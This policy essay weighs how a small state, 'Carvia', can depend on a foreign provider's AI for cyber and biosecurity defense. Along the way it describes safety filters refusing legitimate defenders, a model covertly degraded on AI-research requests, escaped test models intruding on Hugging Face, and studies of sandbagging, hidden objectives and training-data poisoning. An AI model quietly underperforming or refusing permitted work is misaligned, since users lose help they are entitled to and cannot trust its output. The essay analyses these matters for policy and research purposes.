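Carvia could ask the provider to set aside a fixed amount of capacity for allies. Such arrangements worked well in 2009 for governments with provisional vaccine contracts, which took most of the world's supply, as *Transparency in Negotiation of European Union With Big Pharma on COVID-19 Vaccines* describes.

However, a contract with a company may not bind the company's government. Australia told the manufacturer CSL to meet Australian needs before exporting vaccine to the United States, so even the world's richest buyer had to wait. COVAX had an agreement with the Serum Institute for 200 million doses and options on up to 900 million more, but India's export ban still stopped deliveries. Some of COVAX's other deals were weaker from the start. They included a "memorandum of understanding" and a "statement of intent", and *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable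 Access to Vaccines for COVID-19* treats this wording as a sign of how firm each commitment was.

Keeping the promise would also increase the provider's own shortage in the severe attack from 10 units to 40, because reserving 30 units for allies would leave 70 for home demand of 110. To meet everyone's demand, the provider would need 165 units, 83% more than the 90 in use in calm times. AI has an advantage here because the extra chips could serve commercial customers until a crisis. A reservation is therefore more believable if the contract lets allied defenders displace those customers and the provider's government has also signed it. The government would then have less reason to break its word, although it still could.

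### Local hosting and stockpiles

If Carvia runs a model on its own chips, no foreign user can take priority over it. But it needs enough chips for its busiest week, and many of them would do little defensive work in a quiet week. Local supply can also run short. In 2009 Canada gave its vaccine contract to a Canadian company because it feared foreign export limits, and Canadians still faced a shortage.

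Carvia would also need the right to use what it holds. Washington has to approve any transfer of American Patriot missiles, even from European stocks. The Baltic states face a similar problem with their American HIMARS rocket launchers. Adamowski (2026), in *Baltic nations brace for impact of Iran war delaying US weapons shipments*, asks whether the US would let them load rockets from a manufacturer other than Lockheed Martin. A license for a hosted model should therefore let Carvia keep running and adapting the model in a crisis without further permission.

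Stockpiles are useful only against the threat that a country prepared for. In 2011 WHO members considered a plan to stockpile 150 million doses of vaccine against H5N1 bird flu, with 100 million meant for developing countries. Those doses would help greatly in an H5N1 pandemic but probably do little against a different virus. A stockpile can also be too small, as the US found with interceptors in 2026. The closest Carvia can come to a stockpile for AI is to install fixes early and train its own staff before it needs them.

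Carvia could make a reservation easier to honor by asking for less. It and the other allies could use open-weight models at home for routine work, such as reading logs and ranking patches. If they then needed only 15 units from the provider in a severe attack instead of 55, a reservation of 15 would cover them, and the provider's own shortage would fall from 40 units to 25.

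## Who decides which threats the tools look for

A reservation would settle how much help Carvia gets in a crisis, but the provider would still decide which threats that help covers. It chooses which attackers its analysts study, which software and diseases its tools cover, and which findings it shares and when. Its safety rules also determine what a Carvian analyst can ask the model. The provider bases these decisions on its own view of which threats matter, which may differ from Carvia's.

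### Which attackers a provider studies

In 2023 Microsoft began naming hacking groups after weather, with a family name for each country, such as Typhoon for China, Blizzard for Russia and Sandstorm for Iran. The original scheme covered eight countries, including South Korea, Turkey and Vietnam. It had no name for American or British groups, although both governments run large hacking operations. The reason may be innocent, since American agencies may attack few of Microsoft's customers or hide better. But a Russian company, Kaspersky, published the best-known report on the Equation Group, which most experts link to the US National Security Agency (NSA), in 2015.

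Allies spy on each other too. In 2013, documents from Edward Snowden showed that British intelligence had broken into Belgacom, a Belgian phone company whose customers included EU institutions. A Belgian agency could not have relied on a British security tool to report that break-in. The tool might still have detected it, since many tools look for unusual behavior on a network rather than for particular groups. But its maker could have configured it to ignore signs of the intrusion.

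Carvia is fairly lucky here. Its neighbor has frontier AI, so the provider has its own reasons to study that neighbor closely. A state whose main enemy is a small country that buys the provider's weapons would probably get much less attention from the provider's analysts.

### Diseases that a list leaves out

In biosecurity, the provider often chooses which threats to look for by drawing up a list. The US government keeps a list of "select agents", the germs and toxins that laboratories may hold only under strict security rules. Companies that make DNA to order also use it to check orders for dangerous sequences. In January 2025 the government took three species of *Brucella* bacteria off the list, partly because the rules were slowing research on vaccines for American livestock and wildlife.

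That was a reasonable decision for the United States, where brucellosis is rare in people. But the disease is common in parts of the Middle East, Central Asia and the Mediterranean, where people catch it from animals and unpasteurized milk. If it were also common among Carvia's farmers, a screening tool based on the American list could let through an order that Carvia's health ministry would want to stop. Using the list this way would be a mistake, because it was never meant to rank diseases for other countries.

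A developer can also leave diseases out of a model's training data. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025), in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained a model on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. To make misuse harder, they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. As intended, the model does badly on human viruses. But the exclusion also covers the viruses that cause cassava mosaic disease, which ruins a staple crop across much of Africa and would be of little use to a terrorist. A country that depends on cassava would get a model that wasn't trained on a disease it needs help with.

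A state that can adapt models could fill such a gap. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans to show how easily someone could undo the safeguard. The model got better at predicting sequences from viruses outside its training data. The same retraining would help a well-intentioned plant laboratory, but only if the provider gave the laboratory the weights.

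Users of a hosted model have to wait for the provider to change its filters. Fable 5's filters at first sent many harmless biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported on August 7 that an update had cut these diversions by about 85%. For about two months before the update, a doctor in Carvia who asked about symptoms or laboratory results would often have got the weaker model's answer.

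### Flaws that a provider keeps secret

A government that finds a software flaw can tell the maker or keep it secret and use it in attacks. The NSA kept EternalBlue, the tool later used in the WannaCry attack, secret for years before the Shadow Brokers published it. If a provider's government also carries out cyberattacks, Carvia will never receive fixes for some of the flaws that government knows about.

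The United States decides whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw the public doesn't know about submits it to an NSA-run secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five working days to agree or object. If they can't agree, the case goes to a review board that meets monthly and can decide by majority vote. The board includes the CIA and the Departments of Defense, Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security.

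The board weighs a flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations against how widely people use the affected software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how much damage an attacker could do with it. If the members decide to disclose the flaw, the government normally tells the software's maker within seven working days. If they decide to keep it secret, they reconsider that decision each year. Some flaws never enter the process because an agency has promised a foreign partner or a contractor not to share them.

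The board also considers the harm to foreign relations if other countries learned what the United States had known. But no foreign government has a vote, and the members don't have to count an attack on a Carvian hospital as heavily as one on an American hospital.

The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years. It didn't report how many it kept secret, so Carvia can't tell whether the 39 were most of the total or a small part of it.

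The NSA now has a much faster way to find flaws. In April 2026 Axios reported that the agency was using Mythos Preview, although it was unclear how, and that other organizations with access mostly used it to scan their own systems. According to CPO Magazine, the NSA is believed to have scanned its own systems and Microsoft's. The Financial Times, as summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, that the model could help the agency break into networks in China or Iran, and that about six Anthropic engineers worked there to adapt it. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations.

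These reports rest largely on anonymous sources, and the public doesn't know how many flaws the NSA has found with Mythos or how many it has kept. But an agency whose job includes breaking into foreign networks probably doesn't use the best flaw-finding tool in existence only for defense. A monthly meeting that could handle dozens of flaws a year would struggle with thousands. The board would probably have to sort them into groups or leave more decisions to the agencies that found them.

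Anthropic reports the flaws it finds itself to the software's maintainers, but Washington has also built its own channel. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the executive order of June 2 told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA to coordinate scanning, discovery and the distribution of patches. Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse, which is named Gold Eagle, according to Forkast. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) complained that the order did not specify how flaws found by machines would reach defenders. That matters to other countries as well as the US, because an agency that learns of a flaw before the patch is released can exploit it in the meantime.

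Some secrecy about a flaw is necessary until a patch exists. Anthropic has used a technique called a hash commitment, described in Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, to prove that it knows about flaws without revealing them. It publishes a short string of characters computed from its written report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the string, but once the report is public, anyone can repeat the computation and confirm that the company had the report when it published the string.

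Carvia could ask its provider to do this for every finding. Carvia's agency would later learn how long the provider had known about each flaw. But it would learn nothing about flaws the provider never committed to, and an intelligence agency would not commit to the flaws it wanted to keep.

France has separate agencies for cyber defense and offense. General Emmanuel Naëgelen, who commands the military's cyber forces, told the French parliament that the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has a purely defensive mission while his command's is offensive, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 75* (2026). The NSA does both jobs. Separation should make a defensive agency easier for foreigners to trust, but the French agencies also meet in a permanent coordination center, and France still has a use for undisclosed software flaws. Carvia would worry somewhat less about a French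 provider, but for the same reason.

### When the model refuses

Even if the provider shares everything it finds, Carvia's analysts will still have their own questions, and a hosted model may refuse to answer them. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, after the intrusion by OpenAI's escaped test models.

The attackers had got in through a malicious dataset and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the whole log, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

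Hugging Face first tried frontier models from commercial providers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the work required sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2 and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. None of the stolen credentials left its systems.

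Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, and it said the episode was not an argument against safety measures. It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and running on their own hardware before an incident. This gives Carvia a stronger reason to host a model than the lag figures alone suggest.

In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) argues instead that qualified defenders should get full-strength tools, with a log of every action and a fast way to join during a major incident. His company sells software to military commands, and he acknowledges its commercial interest in the access rules. He concedes the main objection, that an intruder could steal a defender's credentials and get the same tools. His list of defenders consists of American federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and cleared contractors, so Carvia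 would need a separate agreement.

Anthropic's verification program now offers something similar, but users with only Defense Access still got refusals on most cyber tasks in testing. Carvia's agency should therefore test whatever tier it has on its own incident work, using real malware from an old case, well before a live incident.

Anthropic designed the filters to err on the side of refusing. It says they block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The filter it added after the June shutdown also blocks more requests for routine coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests in Fable 5's place, and Anthropic describes it as "generally much less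 capable than Mythos Preview" at cyber work, according to CyberScoop.

So the provider decides how many honest defenders it will turn away to stop one attacker. Carvia might choose a different balance, particularly during an attack, but it has no say. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models still describes the same split between Fable and Mythos versions.

When a model visibly refuses a request, analysts at least know to look elsewhere, but Fable 5 also launched with limits that users could not see. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage describing them from the model's 319-page system card, the developer's account of its tests and safeguards. When someone asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building systems to train large models, the model would still reply but less effectively. Anthropic could do this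 by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran, or adding a small amount of extra training. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers were furious and that Anthropic soon apologized and said it would make the limits visible. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

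The hidden limits covered the same work that Carvia would have to give up in exchange for shared tools. A provider could enforce such a deal by secretly making its models worse at AI research for Carvian users. If its filters were imprecise, they would also hamper Carvian engineers who were only adapting an open model to protect the population register, and the engineers might blame themselves for the bad results.

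Allies seem willing to adopt a model whose developer could silently throttle it, at least when they have nothing as good, but this doesn't mean they trust it. ENISA kept asking for Mythos 5 and took it in September. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* was therefore too strong in predicting that allies would not adopt such a model.

### How well outsiders can find hidden behavior

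Anthropic's hidden limits became known because Anthropic described them. An outsider testing at random would have had trouble finding them. If 0.03% of requests trigger a limit, a tester who sends 1,000 typical requests has about a 26% chance of triggering it at least once, and would then have to notice that the answer was worse than it should have been.

A tool can also behave differently for different customers. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to others, whose messages the two agencies could read. Sweden received secure machines, so testing them would not have revealed that other countries' machines were rigged.

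Researchers have since measured something like this in an AI model, though it was probably not deliberate. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 a set of programming tasks and changed only the description of who the code was for. With no such description, 19% of the programs had security flaws. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. The model also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

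Carvia could copy the method by sending the same tasks with and without any mention of Carvia. It would need about 400 programs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one for Tibet. Carvia could afford this, but its testers would have to guess what triggers the behavior. They would also have to use ordinary Carvian accounts, since a provider could recognize an official testing account and treat it well.

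Someone other than the provider could plant such behavior too. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to make models of four sizes produce gibberish whenever they saw a certain phrase, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. This suggests that a single insider might need very little material. But the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would make a frontier model overlook a particular group's malware, because gibberish is a harmless and obvious result and the largest model had only 13 billion parameters.

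Detection depends heavily on the tester's access. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the automated systems that graded its answers. They then gave four teams three days to discover the goal. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. A customer of a hosted service has the same limited access as the fourth team, though one failure is not much evidence.

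Britain's AI Security Institute ran a harder contest, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) by Taylor, Black and colleagues. One team trained five models to perform below their ability, some of them only under certain conditions, and another team tried to tell them from honest models but could not do so reliably. Questioning the models failed when they imitated a weaker model well. A little extra training on correct answers restored the hidden ability, but it also improved some honest models, so a tester relying on it would raise false alarms. This method also requires permission to retrain the model, which a customer using a hosted model rarely has.

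The best results so far are for simple triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that searches a model's weights for signs of a planted phrase. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), they report that it detected about 88% of models trained to give one fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. A phrase that always produces the same sentence is much easier to find than a slight drop in quality for users in one country.

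Carvia can therefore check a hosted tool for crude tampering but probably not for a carefully designed, selective weakness. If it held the weights and paid for a national testing body, it could check more. It can also plant known flaws in a copy of its own software and see whether the tool reports them all. A good result would show only that the tool worked on the kinds of flaw Carvia had thought of, not that the provider was honest.

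### French military software and foreign models

A state that uses a hosted scanner exposes its code and the list of flaws the scanner finds. Exposing the list is worse, because an attacker who has it doesn't need to search for the flaws. France has been debating since May whether to accept this risk for its armed forces.

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath that it was unthinkable for Mythos to scan the French army's code and that dependence in this field could not be remedied (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He also maintained that Mistral's models could find every flaw credited to Mythos. However, his company sells the obvious alternative, and finding known flaws again is easier than discovering new ones. The chair of the inquiry said that even the head of ANSSI had not tried Mythos, so France's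 own experts had barely been able to judge it.

The military does want AI for this job. Naëgelen told parliament in June that AI could improve the security of code in weapons and command systems, and that capable models and enough computing power were what mattered. On June 19 the Ministère des Armées announced in *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) that France had declared defense AI an essential security interest.

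Four days later the deputy Patricia Lemoine asked the government what limits it would set as the EU negotiated access to Mythos. In *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, she accepted that the tool could protect citizens from data theft, but warned that a scanner subject to American law might collect information about the country's weaknesses. She named Orasio, a start-up working with the defense ministry, as a French alternative, but Orasio analyzes video and can't replace a tool that finds flaws in code. The inquiry's report, adopted on July 8, described France as "vassalized" by American technology companies, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*.

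In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm thinks European governments would be worse off relying on such alternatives. He writes that Mistral's Medium 3.5 performs worse than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano and costs fourteen times as much. He argues that a small but lasting disadvantage eventually decides a contest. He proposes running American frontier models in European data centers with no connection to outside networks, and updating them within a couple of weeks of each release.

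This would answer Mensch's main objection, because the code and the list of flaws would stay in France. It wouldn't rule out a planted weakness in the model, and the provider would have to hand over its most valuable weights, which it has good reasons not to do. The French army could still use Mistral or an open-weight model on its own code and accept that it will miss some flaws. It could also ask a foreign model to write general testing programs and run them at home, so that the provider never saw the code or the results. The army could start this immediately without anyone's permission, though it would probably find fewer flaws than a full scan would.

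The risk of exposure is easier to accept for ordinary government software. If criminals can already break into a town's website, the town loses little by showing the site's code to an American company that may help fix it.

### When the provider's threat model is better

The provider's choices may also help Carvia, because the provider may know more about threats. ANSSI, one of Europe's larger cyber agencies, handles about 1,360 incidents a year, its director Vincent Strubel told parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 67*, 2026). It gets about ten reports a day and confirms around four as real. Carvia's agency would see fewer. Microsoft reported in 2025 that it processed more than 100 trillion security signals a day. A signal can be as minor as one login, so that figure isn't directly comparable to ANSSI's incident count, but a company with customers in nearly every country will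 often see a new attack somewhere else before it reaches Carvia.

This advantage is large when the threat is crime. A ransomware gang uses much the same methods on a Carvian hospital as on a Canadian one, so a provider that has studied the Canadian case can recognize the Carvian one at once. Carvia would be foolish to trade that knowledge for its own threat model.

Attacks by another state are often different, because the attacker chooses methods for one target. Strubel described an espionage case that took ANSSI 2,500 person-days, or 20 people working full time for six months. He also described an attack on December 29, 2025, that targeted about thirty points where wind, solar and other plants connect to the Polish grid. Poland attributes it to Russia. Defending against such an attack takes people who know how that grid works, and a provider's experience with other countries' networks helps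 less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Carvia faces 100 serious attacks a year. Eighty use methods common around the world, and the other 20 are designed specifically to target Carvia. The provider's tool stops 90% of the common attacks and 30% of the local ones. A weaker national tool, which Carvia's agency has built around its own systems, stops 60% of the common attacks and 70% of the local ones.

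| Tools in use | Common attacks stopped (of 80) | Local attacks stopped (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| National | 48 | 14 | 62 |
| Both | At least 72 | At least 14 | At least 86 |

If Carvia could have only one tool, the provider's would be the better choice by a simple count. But the neighbor decides which attacks are local, and it will aim them at whatever Carvia most needs to protect. The provider's tool misses fourteen local attacks, while the national tool misses six. If a local attack did four times as much damage as a common one, the national tool would come out slightly ahead.

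The numbers also rest on the assumption that the provider passes on what it knows. The provider usually has good reason to share it when the attacker is a criminal gang or a shared enemy, less reason when the attacker is its ally, and none when the attacker is its own intelligence service.

Strubel also warned that a fast and uniform spread of AI could create a monoculture, in which everyone uses the same few models and shares their weaknesses. He was concerned about flaws in the AI systems themselves, but the same reasoning applies to the software flaws they miss. If a hundred countries scan their software with one model, an attacker can buy access to that model, find flaws it misses, and exploit them in all hundred. Carvia's agency might therefore find more flaws by scanning once with a weaker model from a different developer than by running the provider's model a tenth time.

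## Why a stronger protector's promise is hard to rely on

Carvia could ask its provider to promise never to cut off the service, put Carvia last in a shortage or hide the flaws it finds. Even if the provider agreed and meant it, Carvia would still have to judge whether the provider would keep its word years later, after Carvia had given up frontier AI and had less to bargain with.

### How a sincere promise can stop paying

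No court can hold a great power to a promise it regrets, as a domestic court can hold a company to a contract, so a promise between states usually lasts only as long as keeping it suits the state that made it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used it to explain how two states can go to war even when each knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants, and both would prefer a deal.

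In Fearon's model, state A is gaining power over state B. If they fight now, A wins with probability p₁. If they fight later, it wins with the higher probability p₂. A would like to avoid a war now by promising to make only modest demands later. But B knows that A will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and that B will then have to give in. B therefore attacks at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

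Here c is B's cost of fighting, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the states care about the future. Roughly, B attacks if it is about to lose a lot of power and its cost of fighting is not too high. B fears the peace terms it would have to accept, even if it does not expect A ever to attack.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. A deal breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. If a war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, and both care a great deal about the future, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to break the deal.

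Fearon's example of a distrusted promise is Finland. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands he considered necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two sides fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Finland lost about a tenth of its territory but stayed independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet bases in autumn 1939 in return for a promise to respect their sovereignty, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next summer.

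Carvia faces the same problem with its provider's promise, even though it isn't going to attack the provider. Suppose Carvia has started a national program that might one day train a frontier model, and the provider offers permanent access to defensive tools if Carvia closes the program. The table shows invented numbers for what the provider would lose and gain by breaking that promise.

| | Before Carvia closes its program | After |
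|---|---|---|
| Cost of breaking the promise | 10 | 6 |
| Gain from breaking it | 4 | 9 |
| Net result for the provider | −6 | +3 |

At first, breaking the promise would send Carvia back to its own program and frighten other customers, and the provider would gain little beyond spare computing capacity. Once Carvia's engineers have left for other jobs, the provider risks only its fees and some of its reputation. It also gains more from breaking the promise, because Carvia has no alternative and would concede a lot to get the service back. The same government, with the same values, would keep the promise in the first year and break it in the fifth. If Carvia foresees this, it may refuse a deal that would have benefited both sides.

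The gain of 9 will probably be available only at times, most likely in a crisis or a trade dispute, so the promise could hold for years before it failed. Those years have some value, because Carvia would keep the fixes it had installed.

It could help if Carvia closed its program one part at a time, each in return for something the provider had already delivered. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that also gives military strength. They never fight if each small concession shifts power only a little, but they do if one concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts it all at once. But the provider could still gradually raise prices and narrow access. In the model without sudden shifts in power, the stronger state likewise takes a little more each round and always leaves the other just willing to accept.

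### When power or the government changes

A promise about AI is especially hard to trust because the country making it can change in two ways, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). The paper examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. The first change, which the paper calls the power shift problem, is that AI could make a country so much richer and stronger that a penalty for breaking its promise that looks large today may look trivial later. The second, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change because new people take office or the same people change their minds.

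The second problem can defeat a deal even if today's leaders are completely reliable. Suppose the current government dislikes breaking its word so much that it would lose 11 by doing so, instead of 6. It would then keep the promise even if breaking it brought a gain of 9. But if each election has a 30% chance of bringing in a government without that dislike, there is about a 66% chance that at least one of the next three will. Carvia would be giving up its program for much longer than three elections.

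Patell and Guest examine four ways for a state to back up its word. It can spend money now or commit to spending it later, but neither works well, because a state that planned to cheat would spend the money too. It can stake its reputation by making the promise in public, but American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreigners, especially if the country seems to benefit. The most promising way is to put up something valuable that the state loses if it breaks its word, but it has to be worth more than the state would gain by cheating.

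The power shift and type shift problems apply to a protected state as well as to an adversary, but the remedies work less well for the protected state. A technical lock might someday make it impossible for the United States to take an action that an adversary wants to prevent. But Carvia needs its provider to keep delivering a new model every few months, and no lock can make a company do that. If Carvia isn't reassured, it can only turn down the deal, while an adversary can threaten war.

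On the other hand, Carvia needs much less reassurance than China does in Patell and Guest's most extreme case. In that case, the United States could dominate the world by cheating, so hardly any penalty would be large enough to deter it. A provider that cheats Carvia might gain a trade concession or the use of a port, so a penalty far too small to reassure China could be enough to protect Carvia.

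### What studies of nuclear guarantees found

Nuclear guarantees offer the longest record of how states respond to such promises. The United States has promised to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and has wanted them not to build their own. If allies had thought the promise worthless, more of them would probably have tried to build nuclear weapons.

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Bleek and Lorber combined a statistical analysis of many cases with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that security guarantees significantly reduce a state's inclination to seek nuclear weapons. In statistics, "significantly" means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation, so the effect could still be small.

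Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, separated three kinds of commitment and got a more mixed result. His statistical tests gave strong evidence that foreign nuclear weapons on a state's territory reduce its motive to get its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do. The two studies may partly agree, since states that host foreign nuclear weapons usually have a formal guarantee too, and some of the effect that Bleek and Lorber attribute to guarantees could come from the weapons.

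It seems unlikely that Reiter's correlation arose because the United States stationed weapons mainly in countries that didn't want their own bomb anyway. *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* (2014), which covers 1945 to 2000, found that states sent nuclear weapons abroad mainly to protect allies and project military power, and that preventing proliferation played little role. The allies that needed protection presumably had the most reason to want their own weapons.

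Allies also seem to give a treaty little weight when deciding how much to spend on defense. DiGiuseppe found that American alliances alone had a negligible effect on allies' military spending. Allies spent less only when the United States had also given other signals of support. This fits Reiter's result and suggests that Carvia's ministry would be right to care more about what the provider has placed in the country than about the wording of an agreement.

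Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, found that an alliance with a nuclear power does more to prevent an attack than stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory. A model running in a Carvian data center might therefore reassure Carvia's own officials but do little to deter its neighbor, which would want to know whether the provider would get involved in a war.

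Doubts about American protection make nuclear weapons more attractive, but perhaps only modestly. In late 2023 and early 2024, 110 foreign policy officials and experts from 16 European NATO countries rated their support for a national nuclear weapon on a five-point scale. The average was 1.9. It rose to 2.18 when they imagined an American threat to abandon their country unless it spent more on defense, and to 2.35 when they imagined unconditional signs of abandonment. These answers may not reliably predict what governments would do if they actually faced abandonment.

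### Britain and France

Britain's nuclear history is closer to Carvia's problem than most, because it began with a broken promise to share technology. During the Second World War, Britain merged much of its own bomb project into the American one. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat. Roosevelt died the following April. Most members of Congress knew nothing of the agreement when Congress passed the McMahon Act in 1946. The act stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets, even with Britain.

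Both of Patell and Guest's problems appear here. The United States had a working bomb and no longer needed British scientists, and different people were in charge. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. After Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, the United States changed the law and resumed cooperation in 1958. Britain regained access partly because it had shown that it could build these weapons without American cooperation, helped by scientists who had worked on the American project.

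France had more reason to doubt that the United States would fight for it. During the 1956 Suez Crisis, in which the Soviet Union made a nuclear threat, the United States used economic pressure to force Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt. France tested its first bomb in 1960. President de Gaulle later asked whether an American president would risk New York to save Paris.

*When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (Narang, 2014) attributes the British and French nuclear arsenals to doubts about the American commitment to defend Western Europe. That explanation fits France better than Britain, which decided to build nuclear weapons more than two years before NATO existed.

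An ally would find it harder to build its own nuclear weapons now than Britain and France did. Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, points out that they overcame American resistance before today's nonproliferation rules existed. For several years, a state that started now could face sabotage or sanctions from enemies and allies, and bombing by enemies. Dalton thinks this danger would fade only once the state had perhaps 100 weapons that could survive an attack. Carvia would face a similar period of vulnerability if it left an AI deal, since it might lose the provider's tools well before its own were ready.

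### Reassurance or pressure in West Germany and South Korea

Most American allies never built nuclear weapons, but they may have held back out of fear of losing American protection rather than trust in it. The difference matters to Carvia because a provider that relies on pressure instead of reassurance can leave its customers dissatisfied as long as they remain dependent.

West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but in 1957 and 1958 it held talks with France and Italy about producing them jointly, until de Gaulle ended the project. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. One explanation is that it was satisfied with the protection it had. *The Ambiguity of Nuclear Commitments*, a student thesis at Stanford, concludes that NATO's nuclear sharing, in which allied forces train to deliver American weapons, discouraged West Germany from getting its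 own.

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), a historical study of West Germany, Gene Gerzhoy argues that an American guarantee alone could not explain why the country did not build nuclear weapons, because a state that faces a serious threat and doubts its protector has good reason to want its own. In his account, Washington threatened to abandon West Germany unless it refrained from building them, and West Germany depended too heavily on American forces to take that risk.

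Both explanations fit part of South Korea's history. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country, which weakened its promise of protection and helped prompt President Park Chung-hee to begin a secret nuclear weapons program. He planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, but South Korea dropped the purchase in 1976. The EastWest Institute's *False Alarm?* says the program failed partly because South Korea needed foreign credit and access to nuclear fuel facilities, which gave the United States a way to pressure it into stopping. Narang lists South Korea among the countries that did not pursue nuclear weapons, which is true only in the sense that it ended up without them.

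South Koreans are still debating whether to build their own nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation*, the debate reached the presidency in 2023, when President Yoon Suk-yeol spoke about the country's ability to build them. In the Washington Declaration that April, the United States gave Seoul a larger role in planning for nuclear war, and Seoul reaffirmed that it would not build its own weapons. The debate then cooled somewhat. Dalton also finds at least some public debate about nuclear options in Germany, Japan, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine.

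A third explanation for restraint is that a state can't build the weapon. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that to acquire nuclear weapons, a state must face a grave threat that no reliable ally covers and have enough power relative to its opponents to complete a program. Some allies that look satisfied with their protection may have lacked that power.

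On this evidence, reassurance probably kept many allies from starting a program, while pressure helped stop some that did start. A provider could put the same pressure on Carvia. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a defense website, the United States could openly withdraw its protection from an ally that sought nuclear weapons today. A state that first accepted AI tools because they were good could later have to keep accepting them, because it would lose them if it made any move to restart its own program.

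### Ukraine's assurances

When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Under the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Ukraine gave them up, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested a duty to defend Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

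Russia clearly broke the agreement. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money but did not fight, and the agreement never required them to. Ukraine may have given up less than the number of warheads suggests, because Moscow controlled the launch codes. But Ukraine might have gained control of the weapons with time, and giving them up permanently ended that chance.

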